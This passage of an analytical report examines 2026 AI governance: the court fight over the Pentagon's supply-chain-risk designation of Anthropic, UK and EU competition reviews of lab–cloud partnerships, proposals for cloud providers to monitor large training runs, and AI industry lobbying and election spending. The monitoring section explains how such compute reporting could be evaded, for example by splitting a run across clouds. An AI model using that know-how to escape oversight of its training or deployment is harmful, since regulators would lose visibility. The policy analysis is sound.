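The rulings are harder to reconcile on retaliation. Lin was also judging Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which went far beyond an ordinary purchasing decision. But Hegseth made both designations at the same time in the same dispute, so it would be odd if he had made one to punish Anthropic's speech and the other only because of a contract term.

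### Which side has the better argument?

The government's best argument is about reliability. No test can cover every situation in which a model might be used in a war, and a refusal at the wrong moment could get people killed. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. The government also has a democratic argument, which Katsas endorsed, that elected leaders and their appointees should weigh such risks.

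These are good reasons not to buy Claude, but they are weaker grounds for a designation, because the Pentagon could have let the contract lapse and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers. The government replied that cancelling one contract would not stop other contractors from building Claude into products for the military. That gap is real, but Michael's memo did not mention it, and Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules already appear to cover risky subcontractors.

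Anthropic's best argument is that the majority's reading could let a secretary use the law against almost any modern software supplier. National Law Review points out that a software company could qualify as a risk because it can cut off customers who don't pay, or because it sends out updates. An early analysis in Lawfare took a fair middle position, finding the government's worries about Claude's reliability legitimate but seeing serious legal problems in how Trump and Hegseth acted on them.

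On 13 October 2026, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the administration opposed the request on 18 November. The court had apparently not decided by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

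### Contractors, rivals and cloud providers

The dispute quickly affected companies that had no part in it. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about working with it. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defence.

The remaining designation is narrower than Hegseth's original order. Contractors may not use Claude "as part of the performance" of the Pentagon contracts it covers, and many have had to certify that they don't. The phrase is hard to apply when a contractor's accounting software runs on Claude, or when staff use a tool with Claude inside it for both military and civilian customers. Some firms may remove all of Anthropic's products because that is simpler than working out which uses are allowed.

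OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called its safeguards "safety theater", but as the head of a competing lab he was not a neutral judge. Hegseth had already told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns. One lab's refusal changes what the military can do only if the other labs also refuse, or if their models are clearly worse.

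The cloud providers kept selling Claude, and those sales brought in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, as in 2025. SpaceX, a major military contractor, signed its first large computing deal with Anthropic in May. Lin's injunction probably made these decisions easier, since the ban on all business with Anthropic was in force for only about five weeks. The D.C. Circuit's ruling does not stop a cloud company from selling Claude to customers outside the Pentagon's supply chain.

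### One government, several ties

Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. Commerce Department offices removed Claude from their systems in early March, so the department was largely no longer a customer. But its testing centre, CAISI, kept its agreement with Anthropic, which the two had renegotiated by May.

Parts of the government kept working with Anthropic because its Mythos model is unusually good at finding security flaws. In April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on the model. News reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun using it, even though the NSA is part of the Defense Department. After the talks collapsed, the Pentagon also used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war, according to a CNBC report quoted in Freedom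 Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Officials could more easily treat Anthropic as a threat where they had a substitute for its products.

Michael still called Anthropic a supply chain risk on 20 November, the day after its shares began trading. He said the company's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. But according to RedState's account of the case, Anthropic had allowed weapons development and ruled out only autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

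### Would another lab refuse?

Anthropic's refusal shows that a leading lab can turn down the Pentagon and survive. By October the company was taking in more than the contract's full value every day, and in November it held a record share sale. The refusal may even have helped it. The D.C. Circuit's April order, reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), cites evidence that Anthropic benefited financially, including Amodei's remark to staff that its app had risen to second place in the app store.

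But Anthropic faced the full ban for only a few weeks. It says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, and it told Lin the full set of measures would cut its defence-related revenue by at least half. A lab with fewer private customers, or without the money for two federal lawsuits, might have given in.

One public dispute is also weak evidence of how often labs refuse the Pentagon's terms. A company that quietly accepts them, or decides not to bid, leaves no court record. OpenAI's quick agreement suggests that it was more willing to compromise, but it doesn't show which limits OpenAI asked for and failed to get. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, though they did not speak for their companies.

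The dispute may make another refusal less likely. While the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, a lab that sells to the Pentagon and builds its own limits into a model risks losing the contract, and the secretary can also bar other contractors from using that model in their military work.

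## How do regulators act on the deals between labs and clouds?

The Pentagon acted against a lab directly, but regulators can also act on the deals that supply a lab with compute. Competition authorities can review such a deal as a merger or investigate the market in which the cloud provider sells. Governments can also require the provider to identify its customers, report very large training runs and cut off anyone who breaks the rules.

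### Why a partnership can escape merger control

Merger control lets an authority examine a takeover and block it if it would harm competition. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can also examine deals that fall well short of a takeover, but only if they pass three tests:

- Two businesses must come under common ownership or control. The lowest level of control is "material influence" over a company's commercial policy. Above it come de facto control, which is the ability to determine that policy, and a controlling interest. A move up from one level to the next counts as a new change of control.
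- The deal must matter enough in the UK. Either the target's UK sales exceed a threshold, which was £70 million in 2024, or the two companies together supply at least 25% of some product or service.
- The CMA must act within four months of the deal or of the main facts coming to light, whichever is later.

The CMA has applied these tests to three of the largest partnerships between labs and cloud companies, and none of them passed.

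| Partnership | Date of decision | Control | Size in the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Not decided | Too small on both measures |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No material influence | Sales too small; share of supply not decided |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Material influence since 2019, but no de facto control | Not decided |

Amazon's investment in Anthropic came with a right to advise the lab's managers on important business issues. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) accepts that a compute contract can give a supplier material influence over a lab if it makes the lab dependent on that supplier, which is close to Emerson's reasoning. But Anthropic's UK sales were below £70 million, so the CMA never decided whether Amazon had such influence.

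Anthropic would easily pass the sales test now, even at the £100 million threshold that has applied since January 2025. By October 2026 its revenue was so large that UK customers would need to provide only about 0.2% of it to reach that threshold. But for the old deal to be reopened, Amazon would also have to gain a new level of control over Anthropic.

Google's partnership with Anthropic did not meet the test for control. Google had no votes and no board seat, and Anthropic was free to buy compute and sell its models elsewhere. Google could consult Anthropic's managers, but other investors had the same or similar rights. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) also shows that an authority may know little about such deals. In October 2022, the companies first signed a side letter that gave Google extra rights. The CMA learned of those rights in April 2024, and only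 because it was investigating Amazon.

The Microsoft case was the hardest. Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019, according to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). The CMA did not investigate then because the industry was young and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK, and by the time OpenAI became important, the deadline for investigating had passed. When Microsoft sent the CMA a note about its new agreement in February 2023, the CMA again took no action because it thought Microsoft's level of influence had not changed. It could now intervene only if Microsoft had gone from material influence to de facto control.

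The events of November 2023 prompted the CMA to look at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Microsoft offered jobs to him and the rest of the staff, and four days later OpenAI announced that Altman would return and most of the board would change. After reading internal documents, the CMA concluded that Microsoft had influenced these events but had not driven them. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of the dismissal and little direct contact with the board, and most of OpenAI's staff had also threatened to resign. Still, the CMA thought Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support.

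The CMA then examined Microsoft's everyday power over OpenAI. Microsoft's control of compute had limited OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with some companies that used other clouds. In early 2023, OpenAI consulted Microsoft about a joint project with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the project did not go ahead. But OpenAI had also raised money from other investors and made a deal with Apple. The CMA decided that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" but could not control OpenAI's policy. It therefore had no power to review the partnership, but it stressed that this did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

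OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control over it, but its account changed. In September 2024, it described Microsoft's position in relation to five critical inputs, which are redacted in the published decision, and it later gave examples of Microsoft using its leverage. OpenAI and Microsoft announced new compute terms four months after the September submission, so OpenAI may already have had a commercial reason to stress Microsoft's power.

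These decisions leave a gap that is hard to close by applying the tests more strictly. A lab may be too small to review when a cloud provider first gains influence over it, and the deadline for review may have passed by the time the lab is large enough. The law can still apply to some unusual deals. In 2024 the CMA treated Microsoft's hiring of staff from the AI company Inflection, together with a licence to Inflection's technology, as a merger, but cleared the deal.

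In January 2026, the UK government proposed narrowing the tests by limiting the CMA to fixed lists of factors when it assesses influence and share of supply. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) expects this to reduce the CMA's discretion. Another firm, Davis Polk, thinks the CMA could still review most deals because the listed factors are broad. For AI partnerships, Davis Polk's argument seems stronger on influence, since the plan would keep the existing factors, which already include supply arrangements and financial dependence. The fixed list for share of supply could matter more, because it would give the CMA less room to define a product that a lab and its investor both sell.

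### Investigating the cloud market instead

An authority can investigate the cloud market without proving that anyone has taken over a lab. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can give a company "strategic market status" and then set rules for its conduct without finding that it broke the law. A CMA investigation that ended in July 2025 could have led to this status for both AWS and Microsoft, according to Computer Weekly's *CMA launches investigation into Microsoft business software*. In March 2026, the two companies instead agreed to make it easier and cheaper to move data and connect services across clouds.

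By October, the CMA reported that they had scrapped data transfer fees for customers who change provider and reduced them for customers who use several. They had also begun connecting their data centres to those of rivals, starting with Google. The CMA still wanted them to do more, and did not rule out a full investigation of their cloud businesses. It plans another update in spring 2027.

The CMA has gone further with Microsoft's business software, which includes Windows, Word and the Copilot assistant. In October 2026, it proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status for this software, with a final decision due by February 2027. It would then examine whether other AI providers can compete fairly with Copilot, and whether Microsoft's licences discourage customers from running its software on other clouds. Labs sell to many of the same businesses, so the outcome could affect how easily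 they reach customers without Microsoft.

In the EU, the main tool is the Digital Markets Act, which imposes duties on large platforms that it calls gatekeepers. In June, the European Commission announced its preliminary position that AWS and Azure should both count as gatekeepers, even though neither meets the law's numerical thresholds (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). One reason it gave was that AI tools and partnerships had become "a decisive factor" when customers choose a cloud. The deals with labs therefore helped make the case for regulating the clouds.

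The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny under EU’s tech* reported that officials were drafting a final decision for November but might miss that date. TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* also described the decision as weeks away. The Commission had apparently not announced it by early December. AWS has about 30% of the European market and Azure 25%. Google, which is third, is not part of the case, although it is a major supplier to OpenAI and Anthropic.

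If designated, the two companies would have six months to comply with duties on interoperability, customer lock-in and favouritism towards their own products. The duty on favouritism could help labs, since Anthropic has warned that its cloud partners might promote their own models over Claude. None of these duties directly prevents a cloud provider from owning shares in a lab or demanding a minimum commitment. The Commission is separately studying whether the law's existing duties suit cloud services.

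US authorities have mostly gathered information. Besides studying the partnerships, the FTC opened a broad investigation of Microsoft in late 2024 that covered cloud services, software licensing and AI, according to Bloomberg. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that the agency was demanding information from Microsoft's competitors. Such investigations are confidential, so outsiders usually learn little about them until the agency sues or a company discloses something.

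### How a cloud provider could watch a lab

Competition authorities worry about the power that cloud providers have over labs, but some researchers have proposed that governments use that power. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues argued that compute providers should keep records for regulators, verify what customers are doing and help enforce the rules. At the time, a company doing a large training run was likely to rent the compute from another company, and the US government had just started to write reporting rules.

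A provider would first identify the customer by checking names, addresses and payment details, as a bank does, and asking who ultimately owns the company. This is easy for a well-known lab but harder for a shell company or a customer who rents through a reseller.

It would then estimate how much compute the customer has used:

operations = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of peak speed achieved × time

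Suppose a customer rents 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, and achieves 40% of that speed. The customer would need about 145 days to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. The cloud provider knows the number of chips and the rental time from its bills. If it doesn't know how efficiently the chips are running, it can assume 100% and calculate that the customer would need at least 58 days. The provider can rule out most customers this way without reading their data.

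The provider must also distinguish training from other work. Training a large model typically keeps thousands of chips exchanging data for weeks. Serving users usually needs smaller groups of chips, and demand rises and falls over the day. Heim and colleagues argued that providers could often use information they already collect, such as network traffic and power use, to tell the two apart. This has become harder because labs now do more reinforcement learning, in which the model spends much of its training time attempting tasks. From outside, this can look like answering customers' questions.

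Once a run crosses the threshold, the provider would report it to the regulator. The regulator could ask the lab for an explanation and, if the lab had broken a rule, order the provider to suspend the lab's account. Cutting off compute would stop an unfinished training run but would do much less about a finished model, which the lab could copy to other machines.

A provider also cannot tell from the amount of compute what a model has learned, so a report of a large run is only a reason to look more closely. The provider cannot see what the customer does elsewhere, either. If the customer in the example split the work equally between two clouds, each would record only 5 × 10^25 operations, and neither would file a report. Anthropic already uses chips from several suppliers. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so no independent provider can report on it.

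Competition policy makes this problem worse. The CMA and the European Commission want customers to be able to use several clouds and move between them easily. That reduces any one provider's power over a lab, but it also means each provider sees less of the lab's work and the lab can get around a suspension more easily. A regulator could solve this by collecting figures from every provider and adding them up, but it would then hold a detailed record of each lab's work.

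### What became of the US rules

The US came close to adopting part of this scheme, mainly to watch foreign customers. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers, so that hackers could not rent American servers anonymously. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added a requirement that providers report foreign customers who trained very large models that could help with cyberattacks. The interim threshold for such models was also 10^26 operations.

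In January 2024, the Commerce Department published a draft rule that would have required cloud providers to check their customers' identities, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report large training runs. It would also have let the government restrict the accounts of particular foreign customers. The department had not finished the rule when Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's order, which removed the basis for reporting training runs. Trump's 2021 order on identity checks stayed in place.

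Even if finalized, the rule would have given the government little information about OpenAI or Anthropic, since both are American. Biden's order separately required such developers to report their own large training runs. The draft rule was therefore much narrower than the oversight Heim and colleagues had in mind.

US export rules restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, but they were written for goods that cross a border. A Chinese company can remotely rent the same chips in a data centre in another country without importing anything. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, published in January 2025, would have put wider limits on where advanced chips could go and who could use them. In May, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

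The US Commerce Department has issued guidance warning cloud providers that they may need a licence if they know that a customer based in China will train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This depends on what the provider knows about the customer's purpose, which billing and network data reveal least well. The Remote Access Security Act would give the department clearer authority to control the rental of computing power through the cloud. The House of Representatives passed it by a large majority in January 2026, but it also needed the Senate's approval.

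### Can a cloud provider police its own customer?

Banks check customers who bring them business, so a commercial interest does not by itself rule out a similar duty for cloud providers. But Amazon's cloud business depends on OpenAI and Anthropic for nearly half of its contracted future revenue, and few banks rely so heavily on two customers. Amazon also owns shares in both labs. If it reported a violation that halted a lab's work, it could lose payments, models to sell and part of the value of its investment.

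A provider that competes with a lab could also have an incentive to suspend it. Google would lose revenue if it suspended Anthropic, but its Gemini models would face a weaker rival. Even if a provider decided honestly, suspending a lab could look like an attack on a competitor, and not suspending it could look like a favour to a partner.

Monitoring would also give the provider more information. Jing points out that a compute supplier can already learn about a customer's training schedule, use of capacity, model design and research priorities. Jing worries most about SpaceX, which both supplies Anthropic and competes with it. A legal duty to monitor workloads would give such a supplier a reason to collect more of this information and keep it longer. Jing adds that a supplier may also compete less hard with a lab that pays it well, in which case the supplier and the lab would share an interest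 in avoiding trouble.

Aguirre (2024) wrote in *On Labs and Fabs* that close ties between labs and their suppliers may help companies meet strict cybersecurity standards, but may also make reporting rules harder to enforce, because less information about key inputs is public. Aguirre raised the possibility of "unbundling", as some countries have done with railways and electricity, so that the company that runs the infrastructure has no stake in the companies that use it.

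Separating the cloud companies from their AI businesses would be drastic and would remove a major source of capital for the labs. A regulator could limit the conflict with less disruption by setting a numerical threshold that leaves the provider little discretion, requiring labs to report the same figures independently, and comparing the two reports. It could also keep for itself the power to suspend a lab, and bar the provider from using monitoring data for its own business. These safeguards would work better for reporting than for judging whether a particular model is dangerous, because a cloud provider lacks the information and independence to do that.

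### Has scrutiny changed any contract?

Regulators' clearest documented effect is on ordinary cloud customers. The CMA says its engagement with AWS and Microsoft led them to change their fees and interoperability. The CMA has an interest in claiming credit, and the companies also faced pressure from the EU's Data Act, which covers moving between clouds and under which, TechRadar notes, changes take effect in January 2027. Still, the companies acted while the CMA was monitoring them and could have opened a full investigation. Lower transfer fees may save a lab some money, but it would still owe the minimum payments in its contract.

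There is much less evidence that regulators have affected the deals with labs. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to OpenAI's board in December 2023, the month the CMA invited comments on the partnership, and gave it up in July 2024. The timing fits an effort to satisfy regulators, but the CMA's decision does not give a reason for the change. The timeline in the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* shows that the CMA invited comments 15 months before its decision but formally launched the inquiry only the day before it. The companies therefore had more than a year to adjust their relationship while the CMA was watching.

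Microsoft and OpenAI made a larger change in January 2025, when Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply new capacity. The CMA attributes this to OpenAI's demand for compute, though it blacks out part of the explanation. The CMA then relied on the new terms when it decided that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. Microsoft may have expected looser terms to help its case, but the published decision does not show that it agreed to them for this reason.

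In November 2024, the US Justice Department asked a judge to make Google sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic, as part of the remedy for its illegal monopoly in internet search. Reuters reported that Anthropic, which uses Google's cloud, defended the stake by telling the court that losing Google's investment would help OpenAI and Microsoft. The department dropped the demand in March 2025 and asked only for advance notice of future investments.

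According to Jing, OpenAI threatened Microsoft with antitrust action over requirements to spend money on Azure. The threat may have strengthened OpenAI's position even though no authority had ruled against the partnership. But OpenAI had to promise to spend even more on Azure to end Microsoft's right of first refusal in October 2025, so the threat did not solve OpenAI's main complaint if that complaint was how much it had to spend with Microsoft.

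## How do AI companies influence their regulators?

AI companies have a large stake in government decisions and work hard to influence them. Much of this effort is legitimate and useful, because officials can hardly write good rules for AI models without hearing from the people who build them. Critics worry about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public.

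### When influence becomes capture

A company that gets what it wants from government may simply have had the better argument. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore ask anyone who claims capture to do three things:

- say what the public interest requires, clearly enough for others to dispute it
- show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards what the industry wanted
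- show that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it

Few claims of capture meet this standard. Carpenter and Moss thought the closest American case was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry to the airline business, but they found the proof incomplete even there. In what they call strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new system. In weak capture, regulation still does some good but less than it should, which is a reason to reform the agency rather than abolish it.

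The economist George Stigler's 1971 theory of regulatory capture held that established companies want strict rules because these keep newcomers out. Later writers added "corrosive" capture, in which an industry gets weaker rules or none. In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of Carpenter and Moss's book, Wallach warns that accusing an agency of capture can be a way to avoid debate, because critics can question its motives without showing that its policy is bad.

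The public interest is especially hard to determine for AI. Carpenter suggested on the website ProMarket that researchers could use the aims of laws Congress has passed as a standard. But Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI, so researchers have little to compare an agency's conduct with.

The table applies Carpenter and Moss's test to five routes of influence.

| Route | How it works | What would suggest capture |
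|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Companies argue their case to officials and legislators | Officials adopt a company's position against their own staff's evidence |
| Election spending | Groups pay for advertising for or against candidates | Legislators change position after the spending, though neither the facts nor voters' views have changed |
| Technical information | Companies supply facts that officials cannot easily get elsewhere | A company withholds results that would have led to a stricter rule |
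| Staff movement | People move between companies and government | Officials favour past or likely future employers more than their colleagues do |
| Voluntary standards | Companies write their own rules, and legislators later copy them | The law omits protections its drafters wanted because companies objected |

### What experts saw in 2024

Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* in January and February 2024. The experts came from government, universities and civil society, and none then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most.

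In 15 interviews, experts said AI companies influence regulators through agenda-setting, which means steering officials towards some questions and away from others. For example, companies argued that regulation would make the United States lose an AI race with China. In 13 interviews, experts described direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners. In ten, they described influence through academics who need companies' money or computing power, and in nine, companies' control over what officials learn about their systems.

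Most of the experts feared industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of those three thought legal barriers hardly mattered when a training run could cost a billion dollars. Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured US policy.

The study is a good record of what experts thought at the time, but its sample was small and not random, and it cannot show which methods worked. The experts also named 14 goals for AI regulation, so they would probably have disagreed about which policies counted as capture.

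Birhane, Angius and colleagues take a harsher view in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* and describe governments as complicit. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, they searched news coverage of major AI events for methods of influence and identified 27 patterns, many of them also seen in the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News coverage can show that companies used these methods, but it rarely shows what governments would have done without them.

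### Lobbying

Anthropic first registered to lobby the US government in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $2.11 million and OpenAI spent $1.53 million, both records, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Cost is unlikely to limit how much companies of this size lobby.

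The big cloud companies have lobbied heavily for longer than the AI labs. Microsoft has spent at least $2 million every quarter since 2021, and Google regularly spends more than $3 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). But they also lobby on taxes, trade, privacy and other issues, so their totals overstate their spending on AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* puts AI-related payments to Washington lobbyists at almost $130 million in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most.

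AI companies influence their regulators through access as well as money. Fortune (2026) calculated that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together had 307 lobbyists in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

The companies' lobbying priorities differ. In late 2026 Anthropic's topics included export controls, children's online safety and a bill that would make data-centre developers cover their electricity costs. OpenAI's included copyright, security testing and antitrust protection for companies that share information. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) cautions that a topic in a filing does not show which side the company took, and that a spending total does not show whether it succeeded. Public statements may not show a company's position either. Wei and colleagues cite reports that companies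 that support regulation in public often oppose it in private.

### Two rival election campaigns

Only four of the experts in the 2024 study considered donations and gifts an important channel of influence. By the 2026 midterm elections, two opposing groups with money from the AI industry were among the biggest single-issue spenders in the country.

Leading the Future, a political group started in August 2025, wants light federal regulation of AI. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes how the group copied the cryptocurrency industry's approach of punishing opponents and helping possible allies in both parties. Its main body is a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. The group also has separate branches for Democrats and Republicans, and a nonprofit arm that need not name its donors. Its largest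 known donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who gave $25 million between them.

Public First wants stricter oversight. Its affiliate Public First Action raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Anthropic gave this money as a company, while Brockman supported the other campaign as an individual. The large cloud providers are not among the main donors named in these accounts, but the nonprofit arm's secrecy makes it impossible to rule them out.

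NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* compares the results:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates supported | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were running in safe seats. The two groups competed most directly in a New York primary in June, where Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law. Bores lost, although Public First spent $15 million to help him.

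The defeat may still discourage other legislators from writing AI laws. Such deterrence is hard to detect, because a bill that nobody introduces leaves no record. But there was also a backlash after the Bores race. OpenAI employees objected strongly to Brockman's donations, and he dropped plans to give another $25 million. Two legislators who had written AI laws, Scott Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel in Colorado, won seats in Congress with Public First's help.

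### The fight over state laws

The two groups disagree most about whether federal law should override state AI laws, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Supporters of an override argue that one national system would be easier to follow than differing state rules. Opponents want states to keep the right to set their own safeguards. States have passed the main binding rules on frontier labs, so an override without strong federal standards would remove those rules and put little in their place.

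In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge such laws in court. In March 2026 the White House proposed a framework that would override them, and Leading the Future's nonprofit arm urged Congress to adopt it, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry’s*.

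The campaign had not succeeded by early December 2026. None of the three leading federal proposals would override stronger state laws. Even some politicians who benefited from Leading the Future's money disagreed with the group. It spent more than $2 million on advertising for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida but supported state AI rules that the group's donors opposed.

A congressional override of state AI laws would be a useful test of the capture thesis. If Congress removed the states' protections without replacing them, researchers could use the existing laws to measure what the public had lost, and the companies' lobbying and donations as evidence of intent. They would still have to show that this pressure, and not a sincere preference for national rules, had changed enough votes to pass the override.

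### Who supplies the facts?

Officials who know little about a technology turn to the companies that build it, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes this as a common way for regulatory capture to begin. A lab can mislead officials without saying anything false by choosing favourable examples or leaving out awkward results. It can also move a debate into technical details that only its engineers know well. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that this was like arguing with the military about its own statistics.

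In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed federal rules and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did.

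Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. However, their study leaves out private meetings, and because it counts citations, it could miss unpublished test results, which may be a lab's most valuable information. Companies may also divide the work with trade associations, which cited far more legal and government sources than individual businesses did.

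Keeping companies at a distance could leave regulators less well informed. *Regulatory capture and quality* (Tai, 2016) presents a mathematical model in which an industry chooses between only seeking favours and efforts that also produce useful information. If the industry has some chance of swaying the regulator, it has more reason to produce that information. The regulator may then make better rules, even though they lean slightly towards industry. The argument depends on the information being accurate, which is one reason for governments to test AI models themselves.

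### Collin Burns and the problem of expertise

A government testing centre needs staff who know how labs train and protect their models, and many people with that knowledge have worked at a lab. Collin Burns, who headed CAISI for four days, had been a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic and could have judged the labs' claims better than most career officials.

Burns would also have overseen tests of a former employer's models and those of its closest rivals. Officials with such conflicts often stay out of decisions about a former employer, but if Burns had stayed out of everything involving OpenAI and Anthropic, he would have missed much of the centre's most important work.

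Burns was removed during the administration's dispute with Anthropic, so the removal was probably more than a precaution against industry influence. Officials may have worried more that he would be loyal to Anthropic than that he would be lenient with AI companies in general.

His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and spent more than seven years at the Office of Naval Research, according to Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*. He reportedly led talks with Anthropic's executives about restoring access to its restricted models in June. Choosing a government scientist avoided the objection to Burns, but Fall did not stay long either.

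People also move from government to companies. Wei and colleagues' interviewees mentioned a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, who became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. That is suggestive, but it does not show that the aide arranged the invitations or that the invitations changed any policy. Some interviewees expected more such moves once AI rules took effect, because companies would want to hire the people who wrote them.

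### From voluntary standards to law

A company that publishes its own safety rules can give legislators a model to copy. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, more than two years before California's SB 53 required large developers to publish safety plans. Some experts in the 2024 study worried that such policies set the agenda for regulation. One thought big companies might want to turn their existing practices into law so that they would have little more to do while competitors had to catch up.

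SB 53 went beyond what labs were already doing by adding deadlines for reporting incidents and fines for breaking the rules, so it is weak evidence of capture. But legislators who start from companies' plans may pay less attention to measures the plans omit, such as compulsory testing by government.

The White House accord of September 2026 also relies on companies' own controls and outside auditors. President Trump called it "morally binding", Infobae reports. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has called for an industry-led body to oversee frontier AI, according to NDTV. He would model it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees parts of the US financial industry. Such a body could probably attract more experts than CAISI can, but the companies it checked would have a lot of influence over its standards.

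### Do rival companies keep one another in check?

The best argument against the capture thesis is that AI companies do not act as a single group. Anthropic's money helped elect candidates who support the kind of laws that Leading the Future opposes. Many other industries also have a stake in AI policy. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites schools, lawyers, media companies and healthcare, and says technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. It also raises concerns about a central AI regulator, partly because so many interests would try to influence it.

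Public opinion also limits the companies' influence. An NBC exit poll quoted by NDTV Profit found that two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, and by election day 43 cities had voted to restrict data centres. The two groups spent $50.7 million on primaries but put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections, HR NEWS reports. But voters do not yet rank AI among their most important issues, so a legislator may lose few votes by siding with the companies.

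Rivalry between AI companies protects the public only on issues where the companies disagree. The companies that fund opposing candidates all want enough electricity and data centres, and many want government contracts. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that the lobbying was as much about winning government support as about preventing regulation, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

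Blocking a federal law is also much easier than passing one. A bill has to get through both houses of Congress, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and avoid a presidential veto. The lack of a federal law on frontier AI could therefore be the result of either successful lobbying or ordinary gridlock. Better evidence of capture would be a bill that had enough support to pass until companies intervened.

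## Are the ties different in Europe and China?

Unlike the United States, the European Union and China have national or EU-wide rules that bind developers of general-purpose AI models. Both also have their own labs, which need compute and capital as American labs do.

| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
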